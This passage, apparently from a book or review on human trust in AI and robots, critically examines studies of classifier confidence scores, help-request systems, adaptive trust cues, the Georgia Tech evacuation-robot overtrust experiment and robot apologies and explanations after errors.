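Corbière and colleagues proposed a better target for confidence, the number the classifier gives to the true class, which is 0.25 in the dog example. With ten classes, the classifier's label is certainly right if this number is above 0.5 and certainly wrong if it is below 0.1. Nobody knows the true class of a new picture, so they trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the number. They froze the classifier, fed its internal representation of each training picture to ConfidNet, and adjusted ConfidNet until its output was close to the target.

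Warmsley and colleagues trained the second network on a simpler target, 1 when the classifier's label is correct and 0 when it is wrong. On their photographs, its scores clustered near 1 for correct labels and near 0 for wrong ones, while the classifier's class probabilities for the two groups overlapped heavily. Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) used the same target in a model of human confidence in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*.

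One weakness of the training is that the second network has few errors to learn from, because a good classifier makes few mistakes on the pictures it was trained on. Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on pictures they had held back from the classifier, but that set was small and also contained few errors, and the results got worse on most datasets. They also tried training ConfidNet to predict only whether the classifier was right or wrong. This version was slightly worse at picking out errors than the one trained to predict the probability of the true class, which carries more information about each picture.

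Learned confidence can also be biased. Webb and colleagues found that their network gave higher confidence to noisy, high-contrast pictures than to cleaner, low-contrast ones, although it was equally accurate on both. People show the same bias.

Later benchmarks cast doubt on how much a second network adds. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared many confidence scores on ordinary test pictures, corrupted pictures and kinds of picture missing from the training data. No method from the literature, including ConfidNet, beat plain class probability across the whole range. ConfidNet halved the error measure on one set of medical images but more than doubled it on pictures from wildlife cameras. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found the same for medical scans, and *When Does Perturbation Consistency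 Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate alternatives still rarely beat plain class probability.

Even in Corbière and colleagues' own results, ConfidNet's score ranked correct labels above wrong ones only slightly better than class probability did on some tasks. On a standard set of small photographs, a randomly chosen correct label had a higher class probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 91.5% of the time, and a higher ConfidNet score 92.1% of the time. Such a small difference seems unlikely to greatly change how people work with a classifier, so if Warmsley and colleagues found a large effect, it may have come from the level of the scores and how the system used them.

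### Deciding when to ask

In round one of the experiment, the system asked for help whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold dropped by 5 points each time the person ignored a request and rose by 5 points each time the person stepped in without one.

A threshold of 50% suits a score that is near 0 for errors and near 1 for correct labels. It suits class probability much less, because an overconfident classifier rarely drops below 50%. The threshold can rise, but moving it from 50% to 90% takes eight more unrequested interventions than ignored requests, and a session has only 50 pictures. Temperature scaling is a simple remedy that lowers the class probabilities to more realistic values and leaves their ranking almost unchanged. Warmsley and colleagues mention it as an alternative but compared only their two versions, so their result can't show whether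 people needed a second network or just a class probability on a sensible scale.

Oddly, the rule also follows the person's behaviour whether or not that behaviour is wise. If someone trusts the classifier too much and ignores three good requests, the threshold falls to 35%. The system will then display "I Do Not Need Assistance" for a label in which its confidence is 40%. Warmsley and colleagues describe the moving threshold as a way to calibrate the person's trust to the machine's capability, but in this case it does the reverse, because the people who most need the requests get fewer of them.

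For round two, Warmsley and colleagues built a neural network, of a type designed for sequences, to predict a person's trust. In real use people won't stop to rate their trust after every decision, so the system would have to infer it. The network's inputs, taken over a window of seven pictures, are whether the classifier was right, how confident it was, and whether the person complied, meaning they helped when asked and didn't intervene otherwise. Trained on the ratings from round one, it predicted those in round two with a typical error of a little under 2 points on a 100-point scale.

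That is impressively close, though the set-up made the ratings easier to predict. Participants rated their overall trust since the start of the session, with their previous rating and their average on the screen, so their ratings were unlikely to jump. The model also requires feedback after each picture on whether the classifier was right. Outside the laboratory, that feedback often arrives late or never.

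Another small network then replaced the threshold. It used the predicted trust and the classifier's current confidence to predict whether the person would help. Warmsley and colleagues hoped this would lead the classifier to request help when it was both needed and likely to be given.

### The experiment

Each round had eight participants, who each worked through two sessions of 50 pictures. The classifier's confidence was its class probability in one session and the learned score in the other. Warmsley and colleagues call these the Unaware and Aware classifiers. Both were right on 80% of the pictures. The researchers varied which set of pictures each session used and which classifier was called Wall-E or R2D2, so that neither the pictures nor the names could explain a difference between the classifiers.

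Participants saw each photograph with the message "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and had five seconds to decide whether to step in. If they stepped in, they typed a label, which became the team's answer. Otherwise, the team used the classifier's label. Participants then saw the classifier's label, its confidence and the updated team score, and rated their trust. The team earned 100 points for a photograph if the participant took over when the classifier was wrong or left it alone when it was right, and nothing otherwise.

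In round one, participants reported about 34% more trust in the Aware classifier, a large and statistically significant difference. They also relied on it more appropriately. Each session had 50 pictures, of which the classifier labeled 40 correctly and 10 incorrectly (80% accuracy), so the rest of the table follows from the published averages.

| Average per session, round one | Unaware (class probability) | Aware (learned score) |
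|---|---|---|
| Errors the person caught, out of 10 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Errors the person let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Needless takeovers, out of 40 correct labels | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Share of takeovers that were needed | 36% | 65% |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Round two produced the same pattern, with trust about 52% higher for the Aware classifier and significant improvements in reliance and team performance.

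The network that predicted whether people would help was right about 84% of the time for the Aware classifier and 83% for the Unaware one on data held back from round one. But the counts show that people left the Aware classifier alone on roughly 77% of pictures and the Unaware one on roughly 71%, so a program that always predicted "no help" would have scored nearly as well in the Aware case.

### Whether trust became better calibrated

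As in the first planner experiment, reported trust rose although the agent was no more accurate, so the rise is not in itself an improvement. In their survey of the field, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found that how researchers measure calibration often limits what they can conclude. A rise in trust ratings illustrates this problem.

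The reliance figures are much stronger evidence. With the Aware classifier, needless takeovers and missed errors both fell by about half. If people had merely become more trusting, they would have taken over less often and let more errors through. Both could fall only if people got better at telling the classifier's good labels from its bad ones, which Lee and See would call an improvement in resolution.

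The higher trust was also deserved in one sense. A partner that flags its own mistakes is more useful than an equally accurate one that doesn't, and the instructions had told participants that the machine would ask for help when its label could be wrong. The Unaware classifier did this poorly. Some of the 34% may come from participants marking it down for that, and some may follow the team score, which was on the screen before each rating. Under the scoring rule, that score would have averaged about 87 with the Aware classifier and 72 with the Unaware one.

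The gain in team accuracy, from 90% to 95%, reflects the drop in missed errors, from 4.8 to 2.4, so it is not separate evidence. If people always typed the right label when they stepped in, those missed errors alone would leave the teams about 90% and 95% accurate, which is what Warmsley and colleagues report. So the participants almost never typed a wrong label, which is unsurprising because the researchers had picked clear, high-contrast pictures of single objects such as ships and cats.

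It also means that a participant working alone would probably have beaten both teams. The requests did save effort, which the instructions asked participants to keep down. People typed about 12 labels per session with the Aware classifier instead of 50. But the experiment can't show that a request for help improves decisions that are also hard for the person, as the parole examiner's are.

The participants were 16 engineers and scientists from HRL Laboratories, all of whom had worked with AI or autonomous systems. The small sample weakens the basic finding less than it would in a comparison between groups, because everyone used both classifiers. A larger concern is that the researchers also worked for HRL and have applied for a patent on the system, so participants may have wanted their colleagues' project to succeed. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for people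 with less experience of AI.

### Prompting people only when they rely too much

Requests for help are one kind of adaptive cue, a signal that appears only when there is a reason to show it. Another kind responds to the person's behaviour. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested this kind with a simulated drone that looked for potholes in their 2020 paper, *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*.

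Their definitions compare the agent's chance of success, *a*, with the person's, *h*. The person estimates these chances as *a*′ and *h*′.

- Overtrust: *a*′ > *h*′ although *h* > *a*. The person thinks the agent is better and is mistaken.
- Undertrust: *a*′ < *h*′ although *h* < *a*. The person thinks they are better themselves and are mistaken.

If the person hands the task to the agent, the system infers that *a*′ is larger than *h*′, so it doesn't have to ask about them. It still needs to know which of *h* and *a* is actually larger, and in the experiment the researchers arranged that.

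Participants flew the drone along a road and chose at each checkpoint between its automatic inspection and looking at the photograph themselves. In good weather the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its accuracy dropped to 50%, while people inspecting by eye were right about 86% of the time. A gauge on the screen showed the drop throughout. The system gave a cue if someone chose automatic inspection in the storm and had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no cue.

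People without a cue kept relying on the drone despite the thunder and the gauge. They inspected 15% of checkpoints by eye in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that was not statistically significant. With each of the four cues, inspections rose significantly in the storm. The written message worked best, with inspections rising from 17% to 63%.

That message is close to an instruction, so the participants may have obeyed it without changing their view of the drone. Okamura and Yamada measured choices and did not ask about trust. Choosing the automatic inspection does not prove overtrust either, because it was faster than the manual one, participants had a time limit, and a person could sensibly trade some accuracy for speed.

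The cues affected people's choices more than their results. Warmsley and colleagues cite the experiment as showing better team performance, and the group with the written message did tell potholes from clear road significantly better than the group without a cue. But accuracy in the storm was 72% with the message and 60% without a cue, and the differences among the five groups were not significant. Inspecting everything by eye would have given about 86%. The analysis also excludes 78 of the 194 participants because they steered the drone off the route and ran out of time. Although the definitions are general, the experiment tested only overtrust.

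### Measuring a gap between trust and trustworthiness

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, put a more general version of this idea into a running chatbot. At each step *t* the system computes a gap:

Δ*t* = *H**t* − *M**t*

*H* is an estimate of the person's trust and *M* an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. If *H* exceeds *M* by more than a threshold, the system diagnoses overtrust and warns the person to verify the output. If *M* exceeds *H* by more than the threshold, it diagnoses undertrust and tells the person that they can rely on the system. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, so that the alarm would be more sensitive for riskier work.

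Unlike Okamura and Yamada's definitions, the gap doesn't account for how well the person would do alone. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and a person trusts it at 0.99 but would be right only 70% of the time without it. The gap is 0.09, enough to trigger a warning in all three settings. But the person should keep relying on the agent, and Okamura and Yamada's rule would not trigger a cue.

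Fifteen people used the chatbot, for a total of 144 recorded steps. The alarm condition held on 103 of them. It held least often in the legal tasks, even though the threshold was tightest there, because the gaps were smaller. The warning had little visible effect. When it appeared without any further intervention, the estimate of the person's trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 overtrust steps. People have little reason to pay attention to an alarm that is on for most of a session, although the study was not designed to show cause and effect.

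### Who checks the machine's estimate

Ding and colleagues' testbed shows how much the system's diagnosis depends on *M*. They set *M*'s starting value at 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. The participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, so the system diagnosed all 15 of them with undertrust before the chatbot had answered any questions. The system is designed to respond to undertrust by reassuring the user. But it is reasonable to be wary of an untried chatbot's legal analysis, and an exam score in other subjects is weak evidence that this wariness is mistaken.

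After that, *M* changed only when an observer recorded something good or bad about an answer, and these interventions were hidden from the participants. Ding and colleagues rightly conclude that the gap shows that the two estimates disagree, but not which one is wrong. They propose tasks in which some options are independently known to be better than others, so that both estimates can be compared with an outside standard.

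In the drone experiment, that outside reference was the simulator, because the researchers had chosen the accuracy figures. In the photograph experiment, it was the participants, who could see at a glance whether a picture showed a ship, and therefore whether the classifier was right to ask for help or decline it. Over 50 pictures, they could check its self-assessment thoroughly. Someone using a classifier to assess a mole on their arm can't check it this way, so a confident "I Do Not Need Assistance" is just another claim from the same source.

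Another machine can do some of the checking. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) starts with a robot that estimates its chance of completing a task and adds a second assessment of whether that estimate is correct. This may catch some bad estimates, but the second assessment can also be wrong, so it needs checking too. Warmsley and colleagues concede that no known method guarantees an accurate self-assessment, particularly when a complex system meets a new situation. Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark also suggests caution, since ConfidNet did not carry over reliably to more complex pictures or to pictures unlike those it had learned from.

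A record of outcomes stops the regress by showing how many of the labels the system gave without asking for help were wrong. Anyone with the correct labels can work this out, preferably someone other than the vendor, and they have to do it again when the kind of pictures changes. Correct labels for photographs of ships cost almost nothing to get, but each one for a mole may require a biopsy.

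## An evacuation robot that people followed after it had failed

A record of an agent's failures protects people only if they act on it. The photograph labellers could act on it because another picture followed each mistake, but someone leaving a burning building may get only one choice. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to test whether people who had just watched a guide robot lose its way would still follow it out.

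Evacuees tend to leave through the door they came in by, Alan Wagner, who worked on the experiment, notes in a set of slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. Crowding at these doors can kill, as it did in the 2003 Station nightclub fire, where 100 people died. A robot could send people to a less crowded exit, so following one to an unfamiliar door is sensible if the robot works.

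### The staged fire

The researchers recruited 26 people at Georgia Tech, paid them $10 each and did not tell them there would be an emergency. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each of them to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, where Robinette worked. The robot took an efficient route with 13 participants. It led the other 13 into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

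Once the participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. In an interview carried by the radio station WUSF (2016), Robinette said that participants came out to find the robot directing them towards a back door that they hadn't known about and that had no exit sign. They could also go back to the front door, which they had come in through and which had an exit sign.

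All 26 followed the robot.

Thirteen people is a small group. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had wandered like this, all 13 would still follow it about 5% of the time. Participants could only follow the robot or not, so someone who trusted it half as much as before might still have followed it. The failure didn't stop people from relying on the robot, but it may well have lowered their trust.

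### Making the robot worse

The researchers then tested worse failures on 16 more people. In one variant, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, the robot was immobilised. In a third, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way.

| What the robot did | Participants | Followed it | Waited beside it | Left by the marked exit |
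|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took an efficient route to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Went to the wrong room and circled | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down or could not move | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

Robinette gave the totals to WUSF and Bioscience Technology, and the third row is what remains after subtracting the others. Gizmodo reported that in the dark-room variant, two people squeezed past a couch into the room and two stood with the robot until the researchers fetched them. All six participants said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

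The dark room is the best evidence that people trusted the robot too much, although it comes from only six people. In the main experiment the robot directed people to a real exit, and as Gizmodo pointed out, they could reasonably have assumed that someone had programmed it to choose the best one. That assumption is much less reasonable when the robot directs people to a dark room behind a couch.

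Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. The Christian Science Monitor quoted them as writing that errors during the emergency itself were the only thing they found that convinced people not to follow the robot. But a robot can warn people that it is lost only if it can detect this, and classifiers have the same difficulty with their own errors.

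### Why they followed

In Wagner's summary, participants said they trusted the robot. They had concentrated on it, and few had noticed the exit sign. They rated the emergency low on realism, although their reported confusion changed noticeably. These answers are consistent with several explanations, which lead to different predictions.

The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, which people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, add that people might assume a robot has knowledge that it lacks. If people followed the robot because of its role, many fewer should follow the same machine without its sign, and a stronger influence should be able to override it. The experiment did not vary the sign. But *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided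 Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which most participants followed groups of people running towards a different exit from the robot's.

A reader commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) objected that participants may have seen the first failure as irrelevant. The reader argued that an emergency guide isn't meant to escort visitors, so doing it badly shows little about how the robot would perform in a fire, and wanted both tasks to be emergencies. If this is right, we would expect people misled by a robot in one fire not to follow it in the next. The dark-room result fits, since the robot made that error during the emergency. Still, both tasks involve finding a way through the same building, so the first failure deserved some weight.

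Robinette and colleagues raised a third possibility. Participants may have known that they weren't in real danger, or followed out of politeness, or thought that they had to follow to complete the experiment. Their trust would then have been mostly in the university, and mostly justified, since a university is unlikely to lead volunteers into a fire. Someone who follows a robot to be polite doesn't necessarily overtrust it. If this explanation is right, fewer people should follow when they don't know they are in a study, or when the researchers make clear that they can leave by any door.

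*The Development of Overtrust*, a 2021 paper, suggests that feeling in real danger may make people trust a robot more. When their safety depends on the robot, they may also shift responsibility for the decision onto it. The paper's main evidence is that people did not follow a faulty robot in earlier virtual experiments, where nothing could hurt them.

In one such experiment, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) had online workers find their way out of two timed mazes and offered them a robot guide before each (*The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*). After the robot performed poorly, 53% reported less trust in it, compared with 50% in a version that simulated an emergency. People's reported trust matched their choices fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.745.

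The maze and the corridor differed in more than danger. The maze program asked people whether they wanted the robot, which reminded them that they could do without it. In the corridor, the robot was already in front of them, gesturing, and nobody asked whether they wanted it.

If real danger raises trust, the participants who found the fire most convincing should have been the most willing to follow the robot. If participants were just going along with an experiment, those who found the fire least convincing should have been the most willing. The main experiment can't show which explanation is right because everyone followed.

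### Later evacuations

*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a larger test with a physical robot. A smoke alarm went off without warning, and the robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. The test had 112 subjects, alone and in groups, and 95.28% followed the robot.

This confirms that people will follow a robot, but it probably doesn't confirm that they will follow one that has failed. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), from the same line of research at Penn State, describes a procedure in which the robot makes no deliberate mistake before the alarm. It leads the person to a room and waits there. Four minutes later the alarm sounds, and the robot gestures towards the door.

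In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nayyar and colleagues as a second case in which people followed a robot despite its earlier mistakes. Wagner's group also designed a virtual-reality test that addresses part of the objection about politeness. The robot tells participants that they may leave by any exit and has them practise by choosing one. Later it makes two obvious navigation errors. Soon afterwards a fire breaks out or a gunman enters, and the robot leads participants away from clearly marked exits. Wagner and colleagues expected that people would still tend to follow it, but the paper gives no results.

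Most of this evidence comes from Wagner and his collaborators. In a 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner wrote that he knew of only one evacuation experiment by anyone else that used a physical robot and human subjects. In that experiment, by Boukas and colleagues, about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. The gap between 12% and 95% is large, and the presence of other people to follow may explain part of it.

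### Role, appearance and voice as cues

The sign on the robot's side was a cue that it was able to do its job, but anyone can put a sign on a robot. Schneier took the experiment as evidence that people's trust depends on cues unrelated to whether it is deserved.

Devitt accounts for such cues by distinguishing two kinds of trust. Implicit trust is a bodily, preconscious response that comes before any deliberate evaluation, while explicit trust rests on reasons, such as experience of how someone has behaved over time. Robot designers know how to produce implicit trust with features that don't make a robot better at finding an exit, such as large responsive eyes and eyebrows, soft skin, a better voice, or the shape of a baby seal.

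A participant who had just walked in circles behind the robot had an explicit reason to doubt it. But acting on that reason takes a moment's thought, and Wagner writes that people in emergencies tend to be tense, confused and pliable, and to react to a robot without considering its performance. Devitt claims that a single error, such as an image program mistaking wavy lines for a starfish, can end people's trust in a machine. The evacuation result contradicts this claim, at least as a general rule.

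*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a robot's apparent role can affect whether people help it, even when there is no emergency. The robot asked people to let it into a secure university dormitory. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone helped the plain robot, but 16 of 21 helped when it posed as a delivery robot for a made-up food company. Seven of the eight individuals who thought it might be a bomb threat helped it anyway, as did six of seven groups. According to Wagner's slides, these people did not know they were in an experiment, so politeness towards an experimenter can't explain what they did.

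A robot's role seems to matter more than whether it looks human. In two experiments for a thesis, *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the statement misled them. Another thesis, *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, used videos of agents and found that performance may affect trust more than human-like looks or behaviour do.

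### When slower loss of trust helps

Human-likeness may have more effect once an agent starts to fail. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents held up better, especially when there was more uncertainty. De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience. The differences largely disappeared when the agents also tried to repair trust in a human-like way.

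A replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. They guessed alone, received a recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. Each person received recommendations from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then 0%. Trust declined differently across the agents, but the study found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient, so the original finding is uncertain.

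Whether resilience would be a good thing depends on whether an error is a one-off or a sign of a lasting fault. Suppose an agent is normally right 90% of the time, the person working with it is right 70% of the time, and the agent makes a mistake. If the mistake was a one-off, the team loses an average of 0.2 correct answers for each case the person takes back, or 4 over the next 20 cases. If it was the first sign of a fault that has cut the agent's accuracy to 40%, the team loses an average of 0.3 correct answers for each case the person leaves with the agent, or 6 over 20 cases. Continuing to rely on the agent gives more correct answers on average as long as the chance of such a fault is below 40%.

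Losing trust slowly therefore helps a team whose agent makes occasional, unconnected errors, but it hides the problem when the agent is breaking down. In the word-guessing task, where most people could only guess, advice that was right half the time may still have been worth taking, but by the last stage the advice was worthless. A friendly face doesn't change how likely an error is to come from a lasting fault, so it would slow the loss of trust in both situations.

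People work better with an agent if they can learn when it tends to fail. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of human-AI teams, describes experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which people worked better with an AI whose errors followed a stable, simple pattern. An update that made the AI more accurate could still make the team perform worse if it broke the pattern people had learned. Such a pattern is a warranted cue to ability, but people need repeated interaction to learn it, and the evacuees had only one short walk with the robot.

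The review is less helpful for explaining why people comply with an agent, because Kargarnovin and colleagues accept compliance as a measure of trust. They would count someone who followed the evacuation robot out of politeness as trusting it, just like someone who believed in its ability.

Reducing the cues that keep people following an evacuation robot could also make them less likely to leave. Wagner argues that such a robot may need a commanding presence to get people moving at all, since some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. But the same presence could make people follow a robot that is broken or lost. Wagner expects evacuation robots to need annual testing, like other emergency equipment, because a robot with an out-of-date map could guide people to an exit that no longer exists.

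## Robots that make mistakes and then apologise or explain

After a robot fails, it can respond to the failure before the people working beside it decide whether to give it the next task. Researchers have mostly tested four kinds of message, taken from studies of how people repair trust with each other: apologies, which express regret; explanations, which give a cause; denials, which reject responsibility; and promises to do better. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers think that apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations work by informing the person.

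Some of these messages give people more evidence than others. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one robot's apology begins "I'm sorry for the mistake," but people can't check whether the robot feels regret. Another robot explains that a smudge on its cameras confused it and that a staff member has since cleaned the lens. Anyone can look at the lens to see whether it is clean.

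### How trust rises, falls and partly returns

*Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) divides trust into formation, violation, repair and stability, phases that can repeat or come in any order. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) measured trust through most of these phases. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a speaker and a small screen for a face. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall the student was building, and in the other it reported how many bricks were left in storage. In each task the robot first succeeded and showed a glad face. Then it failed, as the researchers had planned, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

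| Average trust, 0 to 100 | Before meeting the robot | After success | After failure | After the apology | After a short pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 65.3 | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Counting bricks | | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

In the fetching task, one success raised trust by 11 points and one failure lowered it by almost 20. The larger drop can be reasonable, because someone who expects a robot to work nearly every time learns much more from a failure than from a success.

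In the fetching task, people regained 44% of the trust they had lost, compared with 38% in the counting task. Naderi and colleagues suggest that people more readily credit a robot for delivering a brick than for reporting a number. But the recoveries were 8.6 and 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, a difference of only about one point.

Among the individual questions, failure most lowered the rating of whether the robot met the needs of the task, which fell from 86 to 41 in the fetching task. After the apology, ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its reliability and consistency reached only the low 60s. This difference seems reasonable, since a sad face is evidence of a pleasant manner but not of whether the robot will deliver the next brick.

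Naderi and colleagues also compared age groups. Trust changed most sharply after success and failure among the 12 students aged 18 to 24, and the trust they regained after the apology soon faded. The eight aged 25 to 30 regained their trust fully and kept it. The ten over 30 gained less trust after success, lost a lot after failure, and recovered partly but steadily. Among the five people with the worst opinion of robots at the start, the first apology lowered trust further. These groups are too small to support general conclusions about age or attitude, and all the participants were students, not construction workers.

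Everyone in the experiment received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it.

### Regret, explanation or both

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) studied the parts of an apology separately in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*. Their 66 participants, most of them students, played a soldier who was short of ammunition and had to get back to base. A hidden researcher controlled a robot "buddy" that advised them on the way. The robot's first warning was correct. Then it reported that there were no enemies, and the participant ran into one who kept shouting while the edges of the screen turned red.

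A few moments later, every participant heard the robot admit that its advice had been wrong. One group heard nothing more. Another also heard "I am really sorry." A third also heard an explanation that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, which had caused the robot's classification error. The last group heard both the regret and the explanation.

Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 before the error to 4.01 after it, then rose to 4.44 after the message. The rise was clear in the group that heard both regret and an explanation, borderline in the group that heard only regret (p = 0.056), and not significant in the other two groups. Kox and colleagues concluded that regret was crucial to repairing trust and that an explanation strengthened its effect.

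The evidence that a robot can restore trust by both expressing regret and explaining its mistake is weaker than it sounds. The group that later heard both had already lost more trust than the groups that later heard only one, although all of them had played the same game up to that point. A group that happens to score unusually low will tend to score higher at the next measurement, whatever anyone tells it. The group that heard neither regret nor explanation ended with more trust than the group that heard both. None of the messages detectably changed how willing people were to follow the robot's next piece of advice.

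Some participants told the researchers afterwards that the robot's explanation had reassured them. Others became suspicious because it suggested that the robot was working at the limit of its abilities. Their suspicion was reasonable, because enemies can pick up an ally's weapon again and the robot had given no sign that it would handle this better next time.

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed 64 civilians and 65 soldiers videos of house searches, filmed as if the viewer were walking through the rooms behind a scouting drone. Halfway through, the drone reported that a floor was clear, but the viewer then came upon a thief or a smoking bomb. Half the participants then heard the drone blame a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and apologise for putting them in danger. The drone said nothing to the others.

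On a six-point scale, civilians' trust rose by 0.80 after the apology and by 0.34 after silence. So a good part of the recovery happened without any message, perhaps because each uneventful moment after the scare was mildly reassuring. The same may be true of the students with the foam bricks.

The apology made no significant difference to the soldiers. In a debriefing, some said that soldiers do admit they were wrong, but that "I am sorry" is not how they talk.

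Kox and colleagues also had the drone state its certainty before it made an error. In one of the two searches, it attached a figure to its advice, such as 70% certainty that a floor was clear. Civilians lost less trust when that advice turned out to be wrong, and both civilians and soldiers trusted the drone more overall when it gave figures. Someone who has heard "70%" has reason to expect a few wrong all-clears. But three pieces of advice were too few for anyone to tell whether the figure was accurate.

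### Mistakes and choices

Missing an enemy is a failure of competence, and trust may recover differently after a breach of integrity. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) found that trust between people recovered better when someone accused of a failure of competence apologised, and when someone accused of a breach of integrity denied it.

The usual explanation is that people weigh evidence about competence and honesty differently. One good performance is strong evidence of competence, since an incompetent person could hardly produce it, so a single failure needn't count for much. But a single theft is strong evidence of dishonesty, and earlier honest behaviour does little to offset it, since dishonest people behave honestly most of the time. An apology for a theft confirms the theft, and the remorse it expresses isn't enough to make up for that.

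In Kim and colleagues' research, however, when evidence of guilt emerged later, people who had apologised regained more trust than people who had denied guilt. Denial is therefore risky for a robot that logs its actions, because the logs could show that it was at fault.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* that some experiments with robots found the same pattern as Kim and colleagues, while others found the reverse. They also object to how earlier researchers staged breaches of integrity, often with robots that acted selfishly or pursued money, although a robot has nothing to gain. They wanted a more realistic case, in which a robot makes a defensible trade-off and someone is worse off as a result.

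In their experiment, 44 students each went on two simulated scouting missions behind a partner who could detect explosives. Half had a human partner and half a four-legged robot. On each mission, a harmless but startling explosion went off a few metres ahead. The partner explained after one explosion that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and after the other that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged having exposed the student to danger.

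| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Mistake: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistake: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting a mistake restored the partner's perceived benevolence and integrity almost to their starting levels, and its perceived ability part of the way. Explaining the choice improved only perceived ability, and perceived benevolence fell further. Kox and colleagues had expected explaining the choice to improve perceived ability more than admitting a mistake, since it implies that the partner knew what it was doing, but the averages don't show this. They found no difference between the human and the robot partner, though with 22 people in each group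 they could have missed a modest one.

The students learned from the explanation that their partner would put speed ahead of their safety, so it makes sense that they then saw the partner as less benevolent, and the drop doesn't mean that the explanation failed. However, they had been told to search thoroughly and quickly, so the partner was pursuing a goal they had accepted.

A robot can also decline a request and leave people trusting it about as much as before. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot they needed for some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot did not come when the player called. It sent half the players the message "I'm busy." The others learned that it had to help someone evacuate the building first. That was the real reason in both versions, but the players couldn't see the evacuation. After 30 seconds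 the robot was available again.

Giving a reason for the refusal did little to limit the initial loss of trust, but it helped trust recover over the following fires. Players' trust in the robot, rated from 1 to 10 during the game, fell from 8.11 to 4.26 with the curt message and from 7.95 to 4.74 with the reason. By the end, it had recovered to 7.89 among players who heard the reason, but only to 6.21 among the others.

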